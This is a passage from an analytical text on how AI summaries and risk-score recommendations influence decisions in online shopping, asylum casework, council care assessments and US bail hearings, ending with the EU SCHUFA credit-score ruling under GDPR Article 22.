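The higher primacy rates are also less serious than they look, because a summary can score worse on primacy and still preserve more of the middle of the text. Gemma's summaries of product reviews had an average similarity of 0.924 to the first part of the text and 0.896 to the middle, compared with 0.848 and 0.826 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemma's summaries crossed the 0.05 threshold more often because they stayed especially close to the first part. The researchers chose the threshold as a rule of thumb, and the score ignores the end of the text.

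Errors in the labels probably inflate the framing-change rate. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with customers' own star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would appear to change even if every summary were faithful. Three of the models had rates between 14.5% and 16% on product reviews, so label errors could account for many of those apparent changes. They probably account for fewer than this calculation suggests, because a review that is hard to label is likely to have a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

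A real change of label can also be reasonable. GPT-4o-mini labelled the tablet review neutral and its summary negative, but the customer was disappointed and returned the tablet, and the summary makes that clear. One reviewer of the paper argued that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising, and that nobody can tell whether 21.86% is high without a comparison to human summaries. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a single review should keep the writer's own judgement, and that companies use AI at a scale human summarisers could not realistically match. Their reply is a fair defence of measuring the rate, but it does not establish how many of the changes are harmful.

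Most of the changes were mild, with the four original models mostly moving texts into or out of the neutral category. They seldom turned a positive text into a negative one or the reverse, and on interviews they did so in less than 1% of cases. The most common change for product reviews was from positive to neutral. Shifts towards neutral can still mislead people. A 2026 study by Govers and colleagues, as described by Wang and colleagues, found that AI summaries led people to see polarised discussions on social media as balanced.

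### Decisions after reading a model's own summaries

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether these changes affect purchases. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

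The researchers did not rewrite these summaries, so the experiment is more realistic in that respect than Xu's or Wang's. But they chose extreme cases, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The university's announcement that customers are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a chatbot's summary is misleading. The difference was 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, and it applies only to the selected cases.

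Such cases were uncommon, as each of the four original models turned a neutral or negative product review into a positive summary about 4% of the time. If every one of those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, purchases would rise by about 1.3 points overall (0.04 × 32). Changes in the other direction would offset some or all of this. Three of the models made reviews less favourable about as often as more favourable, and Phi-3-mini mostly toned down praise. Although the average effect across a shop would be small, a misleading summary could still lead a customer to buy a poor headset or make a seller's good one look mediocre.

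In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) studied the summaries Amazon shows its customers. They argue that a summary gives extra weight to whatever many reviews have in common, and that fake reviews resemble each other more than genuine ones do.

Suppose a pair of headphones has 100 reviews, of which 70 are genuine and 30 are fake. The genuine reviews are spread evenly over 14 topics, so five are about the battery, and all five are complaints. The fake reviews all praise the battery. Fakes therefore make up 30% of all the reviews but 86% of those about the battery. If a summary accurately reports the most common theme, shoppers will read that customers like the battery, although every genuine customer who mentioned it was unhappy. Neither of Alessa's measures would reliably detect this, because the summary may match the overall tone of its sources.

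Zhai and Ching could not directly observe which reviews were fake, so they relied on indirect signs, such as credibility grades from an outside service and whether Amazon itself sold the product. Under several assumptions based on these signs, they found that the summaries overrepresented fake reviews. Sellers who manipulated their reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar average ratings, and their sales rank improved more after Amazon introduced the summaries.

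These results avoid the main weakness of the experiments, in which nobody spent money. But Amazon did not introduce the summaries at random, and manipulators may have changed their prices or advertising around the same time. It is also impossible to tell from a sales rank whether a particular customer read the summary. The sales data cover a longer period than the few minutes between reading and answering in Xu's and Wang's studies. A summary can affect a purchase even if its influence lasts only until the customer pays, whereas an opinion about fluoride might fade within a week.

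### Moving or correcting the summary

Wang's results suggest placing the summary below some of the reviews, where a negative summary had less than half the effect on attitudes. But reading reviews first loses much of the time the summary saves, just as radiologists lose much of the time saved by the computer's marks when they read the scan first. A shopper comparing 20 headphones needs summaries most at the start, when she can't read hundreds of reviews, and could manage without them once she has narrowed the choice to two.

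Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods of correcting the model and found none that worked in every case. Telling Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser raised its framing-change rate on product reviews from 14.5% to 15.2% and lowered it on interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%. Making the model less likely to choose negative words lowered the product-review rate to 13.6% but more than doubled the primacy rate, from 7.0% to 18.4%.

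Wang also proposes linking each claim in a summary to the reviews that support it. A reader who followed the link from "connection issues" would learn that the tablet lost its connection only occasionally. But no link would lead her to the praise that the summary had left out. Some of Wang's participants asked to see how many customers had given each star rating. Readers could then tell if a summary was much more negative or positive than the reviews as a whole, although fake reviews would distort the star ratings too.

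## AI summaries of asylum interviews and care records

An official who relies on a misleading summary of an asylum interview or care record may make the wrong decision about someone else. That person often knows the facts better than anyone and never sees the summary. The official may need more than an hour to check it against the full file.

### The Home Office trial

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether people who claim asylum have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. Applicants explain their claim in an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker then decides the claim in writing. Some caseworkers did not hold the interview and know the applicant only from the file.

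The ministry's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise the interview transcript. Caseworkers use the summary to get to know a case or refresh their memory, but the ministry still requires them to review the whole transcript. The summary doesn't recommend whether to grant asylum.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the tool in 2024. Summaries were given to 60 caseworkers in the first trial and 45 in the second, while 15 in each trial worked without them. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The caseworkers reported these times themselves, and the ministry chose their two offices based on availability.

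Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The trial's other results therefore reflect caseworkers' use of only the summaries that passed this check.

The ministry also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which appears to mean about six of the 26 people who answered the survey. In the same survey, 77% thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the trial version simple.

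Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. The ministry concluded that the tool had not affected quality, but the two groups had handled different cases. In 11 interviews, no caseworker thought the summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, since many of the shoppers in Wang's experiment underestimated how much a summary had influenced them. To measure the tool's effective authority, the ministry would have had to give several caseworkers the same asylum interview with different summaries and compare their decisions.

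### From trial to everyday use

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. The group is a British digital rights organisation that wants to ban AI from immigration decisions. The ministry does not tell applicants when it has used AI to summarise their case.

Specialists no longer read every summary. Between April and July they checked 203, which Open Rights Group estimates at 0.3% of the total. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 of the 203 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Specialists gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 of those failed.

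If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate on the first check would probably be between 16% and 28%. Checking a small share of the summaries can therefore give a fair idea of how often the tool fails, but it doesn't help the applicants in the other 99.7% of cases, whose summaries no specialist reads before they go to a caseworker.

The 22% is not directly comparable with the trial's 9%, because the specialists now use different criteria. They fail a summary if they judge it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail. In the trial, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The true rate of serious omissions could be higher or lower than either figure.

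The tool has not obviously made the whole system faster. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's analysis of official data, which found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing or the mix of claims could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions.

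Lawyers have also questioned the tool. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) accepts that a caseworker may use a summary as an aid if she properly considers the original material in full. It says there is a significant legal risk if she relies on the summary instead and it omits something relevant. No court appears to have ruled on the tool yet. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the government's borders inspector has asked the group for more information while planning next year's inspections, but has not confirmed an investigation. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that it monitors the tools regularly and that it will publish updated evaluations.

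Ministers say both that caseworkers read all the evidence and that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript. Both claims could be true, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a story may read every page of it faster. Illingworth therefore goes too far in arguing that the tool can save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But a caseworker with a summary may also skim the pages it doesn't mention, just as people who searched images marked by a computer looked at less of each image.

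### The same care notes for a man and a woman

Local councils in England decide how much help older people get with tasks such as washing, dressing and cooking. Social workers record each person's needs in case notes, and Lepone (2025) reports that more than half of the councils use language models in social work. A summary of the notes can affect how serious someone's needs appear.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether a person's gender changes how AI models summarise their care records. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took a London council's records for 617 older people and made a version of each with the gender swapped. Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, T5 and BART, then summarised both versions. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, an average of 48 per person.

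The pairs matter because men and women in care differ in age, health and living arrangements. If a model described men as more ill, the men might really have been more ill. Within a pair, the needs are the same. Let Mᵢ be a score for the man's summary in pair i, such as how negative its wording is, and Wᵢ the score for the woman's. Over n pairs, the average difference is

(1/n) Σ (Mᵢ − Wᵢ).

A model may word two summaries differently by chance, so one pair is weak evidence. Over thousands of pairs, chance differences should roughly cancel out, so any clear difference that remains must come from how the model handles gender.

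Gemma's summaries still differed by gender. Those of men were more negative and mentioned physical and mental health more often. Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* lists words that appeared significantly more often for men, such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". Gemma tended to describe women's needs more euphemistically and sometimes left out details. The more negative wording could benefit men, because councils award care according to need.

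Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* describes one pair of AI summaries based on the same notes, one for a man and one for a woman. The man's summary described an 84-year-old with a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the woman's described her as "independent" despite her limitations. Both descriptions could be true of the same person, but a social worker who received only the second would have no reason to suspect that another version existed.

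Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on the same notes, so a language model can do this task without them. It is unclear why Gemma's summaries differed by gender, because comparing finished summaries can't show whether the difference between the models comes from their training data or from later adjustments. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, and a newer version may behave differently. A council would need to repeat the test on the exact model it uses, and again whenever the supplier changes that model.

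The study examined only the summaries, so it does not show whether they change care decisions. Rickman argues that social workers who read such summaries might assess women's needs differently from those of otherwise identical men, and that this could affect who gets care. That is plausible, but a social worker who has visited a woman at home may pay little attention to the word "independent" in her summary. Researchers could test this by giving social workers one randomly chosen summary from each pair and asking how many hours of care they would approve.

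Swapping details such as gender to test summaries works less well for asylum claims than for care records. Changing the gender in a care record doesn't change an older person's difficulty with stairs, but a woman and a man from the same country may face different kinds of persecution, so summaries of their claims could differ and still be correct.

### A date that drops out of the file

This invented case shows how a summary can mislead without stating anything false. On page 6 of his interview transcript, a man says he joined a protest in March 2022 and that the police later held him for three months. On page 24, while answering a question about his neighbours, he mentions that the police came to his home on 10 May. On page 41, he says he was at the hospital when his daughter was born on 2 May.

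His account is consistent, because his daughter was born eight days before the arrest. But the summary reads: "The applicant attended a protest in March 2022 and was subsequently detained for three months. He was present at his daughter's birth on 2 May 2022." A caseworker who reads only this will probably assume that the police arrested him at or soon after the protest and that he was still in custody on 2 May. She refuses the claim and writes that his account of the detention is not credible.

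Suppose a specialist now checks the summary for errors. She finds support for the sentence about the protest on page 6 and for the sentence about the birth on page 41. Both sentences are true, so she gives the summary full marks for consistency, although neither sentence gave her a reason to look at page 24.

Two different fractions are involved here. If the interview contains 20 facts that matter and the summary states 12 of them correctly and adds nothing else, then

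share of the summary that is true = 12/12 = 100%

share of the important facts included = 12/20 = 60%.

A checker can calculate the first by starting from the summary, but the second requires reading the whole transcript and deciding which facts matter. That decision is difficult because the arrest date looks like a minor detail until someone compares it with the date of the birth.

Language models may be especially likely to leave out facts from the middle of a long document. The Open Rights Group opinion cites research showing that they can concentrate on the beginning and end and neglect the rest. It also warns that they can miss what a speaker only implies.

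The man could appeal and point to page 24, because the refusal letter tells him which contradiction the caseworker thought she had found. But appeals are slow, and Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400. The judge may also prepare with an AI summary of the evidence, though judges are instructed not to use AI for analysis. An omission that only makes a story less vivid is harder to discover, because the letter may say only that the applicant gave too little detail. Some omissions help applicants by hiding a real contradiction, and applicants who succeed have no reason to appeal.

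### What each safeguard costs

Linking each sentence to its source, as Wang proposes for product reviews, might even save time, since caseworkers in the trial complained about the lack of references. But the links in the example would lead only to pages 6 and 41, not to page 24, which the summary doesn't use. Open Rights Group's lawyers suggest replacing the summary with an index, which would list, for instance, the paragraphs that mention torture and send the caseworker to the applicant's own words, though an index can also miss a paragraph. The software could instead shade every passage of the transcript that the summary doesn't draw on. Page 24 would then be shaded, but so would many pages that don't matter.

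Reviewers can find omissions by reading a random sample of the interviews and records in full and listing the important facts before they see the summaries. As with rejected job applications, though, a sample can easily miss rare faults. If 1 summary in 100 leaves out a decisive fact, a random sample of 203 has about a 13% chance of containing no such case.

The applicant is the person most likely to notice a missing fact. The man in the example would see his detention and his daughter's birth next to each other and could supply the arrest date before anyone refused his claim. Applicants can already correct the interview record, so the ministry could send them the summary to correct as well. Some would need a translator or a lawyer to do this, and waiting for replies would delay decisions even if it took caseworkers little time.

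The table compares this added time with the 23 minutes the tool saved in the trial. It assumes that a full reading takes 72 minutes, that a third of applicants reply, and that each reply takes a caseworker 30 minutes. The figures for replies are invented.

| Safeguard | Average cost per case | Saving left |
|---|---|---|
| A second official reads 5% of transcripts in full | 3.6 minutes | 19.4 minutes |
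| Every applicant can correct the summary | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Both of these | 13.6 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| The caseworker reads every transcript at the old speed | 23 minutes | None |

On these assumptions, the ministry could check a sample of summaries, let applicants see theirs, and still save time. If a second official read every transcript in full, the checks would take about three times as long as the tool saves. The ministry's present safeguard, a full reading by the caseworker, works without adding time only if she reads faster with the summary and still notices what it leaves out. The trial measured her speed but did not test whether she would have noticed the omitted material on page 24.

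## Risk scores and release recommendations in bail hearings

Many American judges who set bail get a prediction of what the defendant will do and a recommendation based on it, whereas the summary of an asylum interview does not advise the caseworker how to decide the claim. Courts usually introduce the prediction and the recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes the decision. Kentucky introduced them at different times, so researchers could look for the separate effect of the recommendation in real cases. The icing experiment made a similar comparison in a simulator, between status and command displays.

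After an arrest, the judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return to court or must first put up money. By law, the judge is supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back and keep the public safe. Defendants who can't pay wait in jail without having been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who could not pay $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

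### From a criminal record to a risk label

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Kentucky's officials built theirs by fitting a statistical model to the state's past cases and turning the results into a checklist. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the version used from March 2011 to June 2013. The table shows that version with two invented defendants, Cole and Reed.

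| Risk factor | Points | Cole | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Current charge is a serious felony (class A, B or C) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another case already pending | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Missed court in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court for a criminal traffic offence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
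| Earlier felony convictions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** | **14** |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge heard the risk level but not the points, and decided within a few minutes.

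Cole is therefore a moderate risk and Reed a high risk, although their records differ by only one missed traffic hearing. A third defendant with 6 points, say for a misdemeanour conviction, a drug problem and no verified address, gets the same label as Cole, who has 13. The labels exaggerate the small difference between Cole and Reed and hide the larger one between Cole and the third defendant. This is a form of framing, because the judge would see all three defendants differently if the officer read out their scores instead.

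The labels also depend on how officials weight each factor. In March 2011, officials raised the points for a pending case from 5 to 7. This moved a defendant whose only risk factor was a pending case from low risk to moderate risk.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

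Someone has to choose the cutoff for recommending release, because risk scores alone don't determine it. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had been releasing only 32% of those defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a rule matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. Lenders make a similar choice when they decide which credit scores qualify for a loan.

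After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, from 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. Judges treated high-risk defendants much as before. The recommendation may not explain the whole increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk label. Considering it had previously been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time.

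### Defendants on either side of a cut-off

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each cut-off. The table gives the estimated increase in the share released without money bail just below each cut-off, after adjusting for judges' tendency to be stricter at higher scores.

| Cut-off | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
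|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points, not significant |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the upper cut-off, the label changes and, after June 2011, so does the recommendation. Earlier felony convictions are also more common among defendants with 14 points. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label, F the effect of the extra felony convictions, and w the share of cases in which judges already used the label before the law. Then

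jump before = wL + F

jump after = R + L + F.

Subtracting the first from the second gives R + (1 − w)L = 6.2.

The lower cut-off can be used to estimate w because only the label changes there. Defendants on both sides of it got no recommendation before the law and the same recommendation after it. This puts w at about 7.9/9.9, or 0.80. If judges never treat a felony conviction as a reason for leniency, F is at least zero and L is at most 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 percentage points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

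After the law, defendants with Cole's score were nearly 13 percentage points more likely than those with Reed's to avoid money bail. The recommendation accounts for less than half of that gap, and the label and the felony convictions account for the rest. At the lower cut-off, being labelled "low" instead of "moderate" raised a defendant's chance of release without money bail by 9.9 percentage points, even though judges received the same recommendation for both labels.

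The 4.6 to 6.2 range understates the uncertainty. It allows for judges who had ignored the labels but not for chance variation in the estimates, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The range also assumes that judges had used the labels equally often at both cut-offs.

Another of her comparisons avoids some of these problems. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges could tell from the phone call that these defendants were low-risk, so the label would have added almost no information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

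The law also made many other changes, such as requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some offences. Albright removed those offences from her data, but she could not separate the recommendation's effect from that of its source. The recommendation came from the legislature, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. The same advice from a software company might have had less effect.

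### Who takes the blame

Albright argues that the recommendation made judges more lenient because it let them share the blame with the legislature if someone they released then committed a crime. The public can see that kind of mistake, but nobody finds out when a judge keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble.

In her model, p is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will offend or miss court, and c is the cost to the judge if that happens. Money bail leads to jail with probability q, and jailing someone costs the judge d. The judge demands money if

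pc > qd,

or equivalently if p is greater than qd/c.

Suppose that q is 50%, d is 2 and c is 10. The judge then demands money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, c falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 20%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without demanding money, although the judge's opinion of that defendant has not changed.

The model explains why leniency increased even for defendants whose labels gave judges no information. Albright also cites reports of New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Risk assessments can protect officials from blame, but they can also expose officials to blame for going against them. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after his office recommended low bail for a man who later killed people, partly because the recommendation went against the risk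 assessment.

Research on other courts also suggests that judges respond to public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

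None of this directly measures blame in Kentucky. Judges might have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason. Albright is more cautious about the cause in her current abstract than in her 2025 paper. She writes in the abstract that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", whereas in the paper she referred to judges' liability.

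If the explanation is right, a recommendation can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. Neither better information about the defendant nor training judges to understand the score would remove this influence. The effect could still be desirable. If a judge had been jailing low-risk people for fear of criticism in the newspapers, a recommendation to release them would bring the judge's decisions closer to what the law requires.

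### Unequal effects by race

In a 2024 version of the study, Albright found that the law increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in these groups were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although the law made the same recommendation for both.

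Black defendants had higher scores on average, 6.4 compared with 5.3, so they were less likely to qualify for the recommendation. If judges had always followed it and demanded money from everyone else, this difference in scores would have produced a racial gap of 3.3 points across all cases. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Each 10-point increase in that share was associated with a response about 4 points weaker.

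Albright suggests that the recommendation may give judges less political cover in places with more racial diversity. But the link with race lost statistical significance once she accounted for whether a county was rural, so it may instead reflect a difference in how rural and urban judges responded. She left the race results out of the 2025 version. Even so, they show how a rule that gives the same recommendation to defendants with the same score can widen a racial gap if judges are allowed to ignore it and some do so more often than others.

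### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, from 2017 to 2019, whereas Kentucky did not assign the recommendation at random. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violence. A second formula combines the scores and warning with other considerations, such as the type of charge, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, a written promise to return.

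Clerks calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In those cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and supporting criminal history (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In all cases, the judge had a police account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

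The trial therefore tested the whole printout. It can't show whether a change came from the scores, the recommendation or the criminal history, and its results are not directly comparable with Albright's estimate for the recommendation alone.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect. The judge ordered signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also compared each decision with the recommendation, even when the judge had not seen it. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail.

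| Recommendation | Without the printout | With the printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

The judge became more lenient when the printout recommended a signature bond and stricter when it recommended cash bail, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The assessment probably changed the outcome for about one defendant in 20, an effect that an official looking only at the overall rate would have missed.

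This may also help explain why the average changed so much more in Kentucky. The Kentucky law only recommended leniency, and did so in about 90% of cases, so its effects all went in the same direction. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and a signature bond in the rest.

Imai and colleagues also found what they called suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. Only 400 of the cases involved women. The printout appeared to widen an existing gender gap but had little effect on racial differences.

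### Whether the judge decided better

Agreeing with a recommendation more often improves decisions only if the recommendation is good. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash from someone who would have offended or missed court on a signature bond, or ordered a signature bond for someone who would not. Nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But the random assignment made the two groups of cases similar, so the researchers could estimate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

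The printout did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Always following the recommendation would have predicted both missed hearings and violent crime less accurately than the judge did, with or without the printout. The formula recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 24% when the judge had, usually because the judge was more lenient.

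This supports leaving the decision with a person, at least in this court, but the result depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations were probably too severe unless the county considered missed hearings and new crimes very harmful, so a county that held that view might prefer the formula.

Another important limit is that the trial's original analysis covers only one judge, who may not be typical (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). Before these later analyses appeared, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

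A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin shows how the assessment can settle a doubtful case. The defendant faced charges in three pending cases, one for an attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash. The court official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would go along with the assessment. He may have found the scores informative or welcomed a reason he could state in public.

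### Judges who ignore the recommendation

Kentucky's judges often departed from the recommendation too. If the 15-point rise is right, they still required money bail from about half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reform had little or no effect on the number of people in jail, although the tool recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. The reform changed release rates less than it changed bail decisions, probably because many defendants had already been getting out by paying bail.

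The brief also found that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. A defendant's chance of release could therefore depend on the judge, a problem that a standard score was supposed to prevent.

The effect also weakened with time. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose 13 points in the first months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the reform's effects then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. A court that tests a recommendation for only a few months could overestimate its lasting influence.

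## When the law treats preparing a decision as making it

A judge who follows a risk score still signs the bail order, and the law usually holds the person who signs responsible for the decision. The supplier of the score then has few duties to the defendant, however much the score changes the outcome. Three sets of rules distinguish informing from deciding in different ways. Under EU data protection law, a score can be a decision if its recipients rely on it heavily. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems from its strictest duties if they only prepare a decision. American law exempts some medical software if a clinician can check the reasons for its advice.

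### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely a consumer is to repay a debt. It assigns each consumer to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that the consumer will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

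OQ complained in 2018 to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

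In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered each part of this rule in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court held that the word was broad enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loan applications from consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

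The judges applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, not to the bank's handling of the application, so a bank employee could have read OQ's file and signed the refusal without changing the ruling. Five years earlier, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) had described almost the same arrangement as partly automated, with a bank employee deciding on a loan with the help of an AI credit assessment. He argued that partly and fully automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to reduce their own responsibility. After SCHUFA, the score used in a partly automated loan decision can itself count as a fully automated decision, made earlier by another company.

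The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to. The bank might have that duty, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Any company could then avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else.

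### How strongly a lender has to rely on the score

The judgment does not define "strongly" as a percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another. SCHUFA's legal position depends partly on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to observe.

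The finding also measures how often banks agree with a low score, not the score's effective authority. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. Without the score, the first bank would still have refused 90 of them, because it could see the same unpaid debts, so the score changed 7 decisions. The second would have refused only 40, so the score changed 57. A court that looked only at the 97 refusals would treat the two banks alike. Agreement is much easier to prove, though, because it is in the bank's files, whereas to measure the score's effect the bank would have to hide the score from some of its staff.

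One reasonable argument for ignoring this difference is that OQ needs to be able to correct a false entry whether or not the bank would have found another reason to refuse her. That argument supports giving people access to their data and a way to correct it, but it is a less convincing reason to treat a score as a decision when the score only repeats what the bank already knows.

### Article 22 since the judgment

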